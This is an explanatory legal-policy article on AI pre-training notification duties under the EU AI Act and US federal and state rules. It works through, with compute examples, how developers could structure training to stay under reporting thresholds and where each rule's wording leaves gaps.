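# How AI developers could avoid having to notify authorities before a large training run

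## What is a pre-training notification duty, and where does one exist?

A pre-training notification duty legally requires an AI developer to tell a public authority about a very large training run before it starts or while it is under way. It is less burdensome than a licence because the developer can proceed after reporting, without anyone's consent. Since 2023, governments have worked on such duties for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and have mostly tied the duties to the amount of computation used in training.

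The European Union has a pre-training notification duty in force. The United States government drafted a stricter one in 2024 but never finished it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). Under those laws, developers report on a model's release, its use inside the company, or an accident, but starting a training run does not trigger a report.

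### How a training run works, and how to count it

The models in question are large neural networks, which use billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with random weights and a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. Software then measures the errors and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce them. A training run repeats this process with new batches for weeks or months on thousands of connected chips.

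The pre-training run is the large first stage of training and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then shapes or extends those abilities, for example through fine-tuning on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Throughout, developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can resume, so that a chip failure doesn't wipe out their progress. But a developer can also stop training and resume from a checkpoint months later in another building. A run therefore has no natural beginning or end, and a rule that counts runs has to define both.

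Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in all this. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For an ordinary language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. The US Commerce Department's draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

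Take a developer that plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 5 trillion tokens. The sum is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is just above the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in EU law and far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in American rules. The developer would need nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

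The developer can do this calculation before training because it has to choose both numbers in advance. Reserving the chips, paying for the electricity and preparing the text all require a fairly good idea of how large the run will be. The estimate isn't exact. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic that long passages of text require, and in models that use only part of their network for each token, N should count only the parameters in use. Post-training adds more compute, and a developer may extend a run that is going well. These differences don't matter for a model far above a threshold, but they might in the example, where an error of a sixth would put the run on the other side of the EU threshold.

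The amount of compute also determines how long a run takes on a given cluster, and so how long an authority has to react. A modern training chip might deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The example run would take about 87 days on 4,000 such chips, or three and a half days on a cluster 25 times larger.

### Why an authority would want to know beforehand

An authority that may want to halt a training run, or question the developer about it, has to learn of the run before it ends. Once training ends, the weights are a file that the developer can copy and a thief can steal, and staff can use the model inside the company for months before release. A report made at release comes after that period. The California Legislature accepted at least the point about internal use in *SB 53* (2025), whose definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment"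 of a model and so includes harm before release.

Early notice has limited use, though. A notice can describe the size of the run and the developer's precautions, but the model's eventual abilities remain a guess because there is no model to test yet. An authority that learns of a run also needs a legal power to intervene, which would have to come from another provision. The better argument for notice is that it puts little burden on the developer and that any later power depends on it. Some precautions can also be inspected before training starts, such as the security around the place where the model's weights will be stored, which the American draft rule put near the top of its list of questions.

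When a duty has a numerical threshold, developers have a reason to plan around it. If the developer in the example trains on 4 trillion tokens instead of 5, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the EU presumption does not apply, whether the developer ran short of data or wanted to avoid notifying the Commission. Avoidance means arranging work so that a duty does not arise under the wording of the rule. If the developer trains on 5 trillion tokens and says nothing, or reports 4 trillion, it commits evasion, because the duty applied and the developer failed to fulfil it.

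Investigators and courts deal with evasion, but avoidance is a problem for whoever drafts the rule, because the developer has done something the text allows. Not all avoidance is bad, since a legislator who sets a threshold presumably doesn't mind if some companies build smaller models to stay below it. Avoidance is worrying when a developer still builds an equally capable model and the authority gets no notice of it.

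### Where the rules stand

The table gives the position in December 2026 for the rules that come up most often.

| Rule | Line | What sets off a report | When it is due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP | The model meets the line, or the provider comes to know that it will | Without delay, two weeks at most | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Commerce Department proposal of 2024 | 10^26 operations | A run under way, or planned within six months | Four fixed dates a year | Never final; parent order rescinded in January 2025 |
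| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Deployment, internal-use risk assessments, safety incidents | Before or at deployment; every three months; within 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Deployment and safety incidents | Around deployment; within 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Deployment and safety incidents | Before deployment; within 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
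| US voluntary framework of 2026 | Classified test of cyber ability | The developer's own choice | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners | Final in August 2026; text unpublished as of September |

### The European Union

The EU's duty falls on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The AI Act classifies models with "high-impact capabilities" as carrying systemic risk, and Article 51 presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

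Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model qualifies. This text is from the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the consolidated version of 27 July 2026. That version follows the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus and marks no change to this article.

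This duty can apply before training only because of the words about knowledge. If the example run lasts 90 days at a steady pace, it passes 10^25 FLOP on day 75, when the model has been trained on about 4.2 trillion of its 5 trillion tokens. If the clock started only then, the notice would be due on day 89, one day before training ends. But the provider chose 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens before training began. If it "knew" the total at that point, the two weeks may run out before training starts or early in the run. The deadline therefore depends on when a plan is firm enough to count as knowledge.

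Even on the strict reading, a provider could finish a large training run before the two-week deadline. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 40% of that speed would finish the example run in three and a half days. If the provider started training the day it settled its plans, it could finish more than a week before the outer deadline. Only the words "without delay" could then require it to notify the Commission before the run ended.

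A provider that disputes its model's classification must still notify the Commission. Under Article 52, it may submit arguments with the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects these arguments as unconvincing, the classification stands. The Commission may also designate a model itself when it becomes aware of one with systemic risk that nobody has notified, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must keep a public list of the models it has classified. To contest a designation, a provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

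A provider whose model is classified as carrying systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. A company might want to avoid classification because of these duties rather than the notice itself, which takes almost no effort.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but its power to fine these providers began only on 2 August 2026. During that first year, a provider that failed to notify broke the law without risking a fine from the Commission.

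### The American scheme that never took effect

The United States came closest to requiring developers to report future training runs. Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broad models with tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President collect information about the country's industrial base. Commerce began by sending a one-off mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models.

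Commerce proposed the permanent version on 11 September 2024. According to the Federal Register notice, a company would have had to report if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have had to report acquiring or building a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Commerce left those to a separate survey. The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American companies, their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States.

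Companies had to email a notice by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each time listing everything planned for the next six months. The notice could be brief. Commerce would then send questions about the run, the physical and digital protection of the training process, who held the weights and the results of safety testing. The company would have 30 days to reply. If its answers were incomplete, it had 14 days to complete them, and it had seven days to answer any further questions.

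Under the rule, a company that had reported once would have had to send either a new report or a statement that it had nothing to report for each of the next seven quarters. A company that concealed a run by stating it had nothing to report would have been making a false statement to the government, which is harder to excuse than forgetting to send a report.

With fixed reporting dates, however, a run could finish before Commerce heard of it. If a company decided on a run on 20 April and started it on 1 May, its next report would be due on 15 July. A cluster just at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the run would be over by the end of May, about six weeks before the report was due. In practice, companies plan runs of that size well ahead, so the April report should have covered most of them, provided that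 early plans counted as plans. Commerce asked for comments on whether companies should report quarterly or at some other interval.

The department expected few reports, estimating that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. The paperwork would have taken the companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. The proposal set no fine of its own, but the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information that the government demands under the Act, with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, so the prison term may have been the stronger deterrent.

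None of it came into force. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then. The policy database AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the text as a proposal that was never enacted or finalised. The revocation removed the mandate that the proposal was meant to carry out. The proposal is still useful as a drafting example because it is the fullest attempt so far to put a duty to report planned runs into legal language.

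### California, New York and Illinois

After the order ended, California adopted its 10^26 figure in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in the first week of July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws were deliberately coordinated, though Illinois is the only American jurisdiction to require an independent audit.

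California's law comes close to a pre-training notification duty but does not impose one. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the law's threshold. A company can therefore fall under the law on the first day of a run because of the computing power it intends to use.

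The law's requirements apply later or concern something else. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website, covering such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It doesn't have to send this report to any authority. A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

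The three-monthly summaries are the closest thing to early warning, because the state may learn from them about a model the public has never seen. But a company writes a summary only after its staff have started using a model and it has made an assessment, so the summary can hardly serve as notice that a training run is about to begin.

The Act's penalties are modest and apply only to large frontier developers. A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, or makes a false statement about its risks, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold still has duties under the Act, but faces no such penalty for breaking them.

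By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider how well a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible", and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The California Legislature wrote this to give companies certainty, not to give the state notice. But a notification duty would also need a definition that companies can apply before training, so part of the groundwork would be in place if the legislature ever wanted one.

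New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as closely mirroring SB 53 and New York's overhauled RAISE Act, with reports due before deployment. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a similar two-tier division of developers, again at $500 million in revenue. Developers must report incidents faster than in California. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline, and Governor Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

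Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists, among the duties common to all three states, a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state. California's SB 53 as enacted requires no such filing, so the firm seems to be mistaken about California or speaking loosely. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2027. Such a filing could help a state identify which companies to watch, but it is not notice of a particular training run. None of the four firms describes a duty in New York or Illinois to give that notice before training starts.

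So no state law appears to require notice before training, probably because these laws serve a different purpose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state and international rules on published safety frameworks. Under this approach, companies write down how they manage risk and are accountable to the public for following it. Regulators read these documents and receive incident reports, so they have no particular need to know when a training run starts.

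At 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the running example reaches 12% of the American threshold, so its developer isn't a frontier developer under California law, but it must still notify the European Commission under EU law.

### The federal voluntary framework

Voluntary review has replaced the old federal reporting scheme. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

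The order differs from a notification duty in three important ways. Its threshold is a capability, which an agency has to measure on an actual model, rather than an amount of compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. Its timetable counts back from a model's release. Participation is also voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Developers can ask the government about models still "under development", and some might well want to, but the order doesn't require them to tell the government anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

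Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House announced a final framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a starting date. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) described the order as a request for previews of powerful models before their public release. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and criticised the NSA's role in both setting the standard and deciding who meets it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers or whether a developer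 has kept one out of it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made further promises on 29 September, when they signed an accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord centres on internal controls and independent audits. The President called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball. Congress remained at an impasse over legislation. The accord strengthens oversight within the companies but does not give the government advance notice of training runs.

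The US government can act against a model it objects to. The Congressional Research Service mentions in passing that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which people were already using. This suggests that the government is willing to act once it knows about a model, which makes the absence of any duty to notify it before training more striking.

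### South Korea and China

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI systems above a threshold of cumulative training compute, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. Operators must identify and reduce risks across the life of the system and send the results to the science ministry. But the threshold refers to compute already used in training, and the article sets no date for reporting before a run, so it is closer to the American state laws than to Article 52 of the EU AI Act.

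China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and contain no compute threshold. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people has to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The Measures do not cover research and development that the company does not offer to the public in China, however large the training run.

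## Can one training effort be split into runs that each stay below the threshold?

A developer can easily avoid a rule that counts each run separately by splitting its training into runs that each stay below the threshold. Splitting helps much less when the rule counts all the computation behind a model, which is how the European Commission reads the AI Act. The American texts fall somewhere in between, and how much splitting helps under each one depends on a few words.

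The developer from the earlier example, with a 400-billion-parameter model and 5 trillion tokens of text, could instead divide the text into three equal parts of about 1.67 trillion tokens each and train on them one after another. It would save a checkpoint after each part and start the next run from it.

| Run | Compute of this run | Model's total so far | Above 10^25 if each run counts alone? | Above 10^25 if the whole history counts? |
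|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Second | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Third | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes, from halfway through |

The finished model is the same under either rule. It is also practically the same as one trained without interruption, provided the developer restores the training software's settings along with the weights, because the chips do the same arithmetic with two pauses in it. A developer may lose some efficiency at the restarts if it polishes each stage into a finished product before continuing, but it doesn't have to do that. Splitting training into consecutive runs therefore reduces the model's capability by almost nothing, and a rule that counted each run alone would set no real limit, since a developer planning a run ten times larger would just need more pauses.

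### What the Commission adds together

The EU AI Act's threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute. A developer could still argue that its second run creates a new model whose count starts at zero, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) largely rule out that argument.

In paragraph 23, the Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which it describes in a footnote as the foundational run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. The second and third runs therefore continue the first model, and their compute counts toward its total. Clifford Chance (2025) also treats the large pre-training run as the central concept when a provider changes its own model.

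The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working document from April of that year, proposed a looser rule. A provider would have created a "distinct model" by doing another large pre-training run, or by modifying its own model using more than a third of the threshold, roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Since each run in the example uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer could have argued, though not strongly, that it had made three models, each with its own count. The argument was weak because the draft added old and new compute together when an outside company built on a smaller model, and the Commission would probably not have treated the original developer more leniently. The July text keeps the one-third test only for modifications by other companies, so the developer can no longer make this argument.

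Splitting doesn't delay the notice much either. Under paragraph 31, a provider should estimate the cumulative compute before it starts the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission if the estimate meets the threshold. If the developer intends all three runs from the outset, its estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the two weeks for notifying start then. If it intends only the first, it has to monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle and notify once it can foresee crossing the threshold. Pausing for a year before the third run doesn't reduce the total compute.

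The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that wanted consecutive runs counted separately would have to persuade the court that "cumulative" has a narrower meaning than it seems to.

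### Calling the first run an experiment

The footnote on large pre-training runs does leave a loophole. Such a run "may take place after smaller experimental training runs", which suggests that the experiments come before the model's lifecycle begins. The developer might call its first run an experiment and count compute only from the second, for a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The label achieves little if the second run reuses the first run's weights. Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, a provider should count the compute used to produce any existing weights that it builds into a model. The European Commission gives "weight initialisation", which means starting training from such weights, as an example. The second run starts from the first run's checkpoint, so the provider should count the missing 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also be hard to describe the first run as "smaller" when it is the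 same size as the others.

If the developer instead discards the first run's weights and starts again from random ones, the first run's compute doesn't count toward the threshold. Paragraph 122 excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. This seems right, because the developer then has to pay for the whole training again.

The start of the lifecycle is still arguable. If the first run really was an experiment, and the developer decided only afterwards to build on it, the lifecycle might begin with the second run. In a 90-day programme, the developer would then make its first formal estimate a month later than it otherwise would, but it would gain no exemption.

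### The American wordings

The American threshold is 10^26 operations, a figure the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal took from the 2023 executive order (Mayer Brown, 2024). Scaled up tenfold for this threshold, the example becomes three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations, which total 1.2 × 10^26. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the department applied the threshold to "any AI model training run" and included no clause for adding runs together.

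Commerce could have pointed to its broad definition of a training run, "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Three stages in the training of one model might well be one such process. But a company would have had a decent case for not notifying. The definition also covers fine-tuning, which suggests that a single stage can be a training run by itself, and courts tend to read an unclear duty narrowly when breaking it is a crime, as it was here.

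The company might have had to report anyway under the separate duty for clusters above 10^20 operations per second, since splitting a run doesn't make the cluster smaller. Once a company had reported a cluster, Commerce would also have asked about any current or planned training of dual-use foundation models, however little compute it used. But a company could have stayed below the cluster threshold too. A cluster just under it, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would have finished each of the three runs in less than 12 days.

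California's wording is better on this point. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to count the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" they apply to an earlier foundation model. Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens is surely a material modification, so the compute from all three runs counts toward the threshold. A developer could try splitting the work into stages so small that none seemed material alone, but a court that looked at the whole programme would probably reject this.

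### Parallel runs and merged weights

Suppose the developer trains three copies of the model at the same time, each on a different third of the text, and then merges them, for instance by averaging their corresponding weights. The merge takes hardly any computation.

This kind of splitting makes the final model less capable. Each copy learns from only a third of the text, and averaging the copies loses some of what they learned. If they started from different random weights, each network may store the same skill in a different place, and a plain average can ruin it. Copies that branch off from a shared checkpoint merge better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), concludes that merging generally brings diminishing returns for the compute used.

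Under paragraph 121, the provider must still count the compute used for all the combined weights, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If those weights share a base model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base's compute only once, and nothing in the Commission's wording suggests otherwise. For example, if a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model and the same again on each of two branches, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding up each branch's full history would count the base twice and give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

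The American texts cover merging less clearly. Under the Commerce proposal, each of the three runs would stay below the threshold, and the merge wouldn't count as training, since averaging weights involves no learning from data. California's list covers an original run and "subsequent" changes, but parallel runs don't follow one another. The state could argue that the list only sets out what the count must include, and that a frontier model is any foundation model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. That is probably the better reading, though the statute doesn't settle it.

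A developer could also leave the three models unmerged and send each question to whichever handles it best. Paragraph 121 doesn't cover such an ensemble, because the models' weights stay separate. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the compute either, because they think an ensemble makes better use of abilities its models already have and rarely produces new ones.

### Does adding everything up overstate capability?

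Developers train in stages and merge weights for ordinary engineering reasons. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 as evidence that merging parallel branches is standard at some companies, and report that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. If every operation counts toward the threshold, the total for a developer that works this way can rise much faster than its model's ability. Erben and colleagues accept this objection, and also worry that a threshold could discourage research into techniques that use a lot of compute now but might prove useful later.

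They propose counting computation by default and allowing defined exclusions. Under their first rule, R1, a developer counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are made specifically for this model and depend on the model's current state. Developers don't count abandoned experimental branches or the computation used to produce a standard dataset that other developers could reuse.

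The second question matters because of systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to update its weights based on the result. A rule that counted only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

Under their rule R2, a developer would estimate its compute once from its hardware use and once from the model's size and data, then report the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together). In 23 comparisons, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gave 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.26 × 10^25, the developer would report about 1.06 × 10^25 and exceed the EU threshold.

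The European Commission instead lets providers choose their method and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could therefore be 1.2 × 10^25. For a model as close to the threshold as the running example, this tolerance may matter more than any splitting. But it applies only to honest mistakes, because the estimate must reflect the provider's best judgement and the provider must document its assumptions.

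Under R3, a developer could leave small operations out of its detailed accounts if together they made up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asked for them. None of the three runs qualifies, since each is a third of the total. But if nearly a fifth of the example's compute went into minor techniques, leaving them out would reduce the count to just over 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Erben and colleagues tolerate errors of this size because compute thresholds differ by factors of ten.

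One exclusion proposed by Erben and colleagues looks too generous. A developer can use several trained models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some subnetworks process each token. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the original models. Three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore add 4 × 10^24 to the new model's total instead of 1.2 × 10^25, and ten models of 10^25 each would add 10^25 instead of 10^26. They admit that this could allow "hiding" FLOP, but they know of no evidence that developers do it or that it would save compute, and they suggest revisiting the rule if that changes.

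The Commission includes the compute behind all the reused weights, which seems safer. If the count overstates a model's ability, the provider can contest the classification, for instance with benchmark forecasts, but if the count is too low, the Commission gets no notice. Overcounting still burdens the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence.

The Commission's own text leaves a larger gap for distillation, in which a developer trains one model and uses its outputs to teach another. Paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train the first model, called the parent, from the second model's total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a parent with 400 billion parameters and the same amount to train a second model. The second model's total must also include the compute used to generate unpublished training text with the parent, but generating a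 trillion tokens adds only 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is therefore 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the two models together took about twice that.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines differently, and would count the original model's compute for smaller versions made from it. Paragraph 23 gives this reading some support, since it lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, but the reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion in paragraph 122. Erben and colleagues give a practical reason for the exclusion, which is that nobody can reliably work out how much of the original model's training goes into improving the data for the smaller model.

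### Affiliates and partners

The developer could also give each of the three runs to a different company. If the companies train in turn and pass the checkpoint along, the model loses no more capability than if one company had paused twice. If they train in parallel, merging the results reduces the model's capability. Each company also gets a full copy of very valuable weights, which probably deters many developers from sharing the work outside their own group.

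Under EU law, compute that a subsidiary or contractor uses to train on the provider's behalf counts toward the provider's total. Under paragraph 51 of the guidelines, the provider in a consortium is usually the coordinator, but it might be the consortium itself, and the Commission will decide case by case. The partners' compute counts toward one total either way, because paragraph 121 isn't limited to weights that the provider trained itself. It remains uncertain who has to notify, and when that body knows enough about its partners' plans to do so. This could delay a loose partnership with no clear coordinator by weeks.

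A sister company might claim that it acted independently and is therefore a separate modifier, subject to the one-third test. The Commission would look at the facts, and says that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. A group that keeps the weights on shared servers under one management would struggle to show that its members acted independently.

California's law is weaker here. It combines affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is "large", but it doesn't say to combine their compute. A frontier developer is defined only by the computing power of a single "person". If three affiliates each carry out 4 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the model passes 10^26, yet each affiliate can say that it used less than half of that. The last affiliate to train the model is the most likely to be covered, because the count for its model includes the original run.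 But a court might well conclude that lawmakers meant to keep affiliates' compute separate, since they combined only revenue.

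## Does training that starts from an existing model count?

Under EU law, whether further training of an existing model counts toward the notification threshold depends largely on who does it. A developer that resumes training its own model must add the new compute to the old. If an independent company does the same training, it seems that nobody has to notify the Commission, even when the total passes 10^25 FLOP. A developer can also train a new model on an existing model's outputs, in which case the compute used to train the existing model isn't counted.

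### When a developer returns to its own model

Continued pretraining is further large-scale training that starts from an existing checkpoint. A developer might use it to update an ageing model or to add data in languages that the first run covered thinly. The developer that stopped at 4 trillion tokens and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, could return to its checkpoint a year later and train on another trillion tokens. This would add 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25.

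That developer has to notify, because under the lifecycle rule a provider's own further training never produces a new model. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, reaches the same conclusion.

The count is less clear when a developer makes two products from one checkpoint. Suppose it trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 3 × 10^24 on a version for programmers and the same on a version for scientists. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but if both belong to the lifecycle of a single model, that model has used 1.2 × 10^25. The European Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the extra training for scientists contributes nothing to the programmers' version. Counting each version separately is therefore probably right, though the guidelines don't say so.

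The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That date presumably stands, since the Digital Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, according to the explanatory page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The guidelines add that the extra time covers such a model throughout its lifecycle. If the developer in the example released its model in June 2025 and adds the trillion tokens in December 2026, it could argue that this is still the same model and that no notice is due until August 2027. The lifecycle rule normally works against a provider, but here it would help the developer delay notice. The Commission would probably object if a developer claimed the extra time after multiplying the compute several times over, but the text sets no limit.

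Developers with unreleased models got no such extension. If a provider had trained, was training or was planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it after that date, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks.

### When an independent company does the training

A downstream modifier is a company that further trains a model made by another, independent company. Such modification is common because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and adapt. The AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, so the European Commission proposes a test in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than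 a third of the compute used to train the original.

A third of the original model's 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is 3.2 × 10^24. A company that trains the model further with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP has used 25% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider under this test. But the model's total training compute is now 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as if the original developer had done the additional training.

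Apparently nobody has to notify the authorities in this case, although this is an inference, because the guidelines don't address it directly. Article 52 places the duty on the provider, and the modifier isn't one. The original developer is a provider, but of a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The modifier's compute isn't added to that total, because the model's lifecycle includes only work that the developer does itself or has done on its behalf.

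A modifier that relied on the one-third test would be taking some risk, because the test is only indicative. The Commission could find that a 25% addition had changed the model significantly. The modifier would then be a provider and would have to count the training behind the weights it had reused, which would put the total above the threshold. A court could also find that the modifier was a provider under the Act's own definition, which doesn't depend on any share of compute.

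The table applies the guidelines' wording to five cases.

| Who does the further training | Original | Addition | Total | Who must notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 (25%) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Original developer |
| Independent company | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 (25%) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Apparently nobody |
| Independent company | 9.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 (37.5%) | 1.32 × 10^25 | Independent company |
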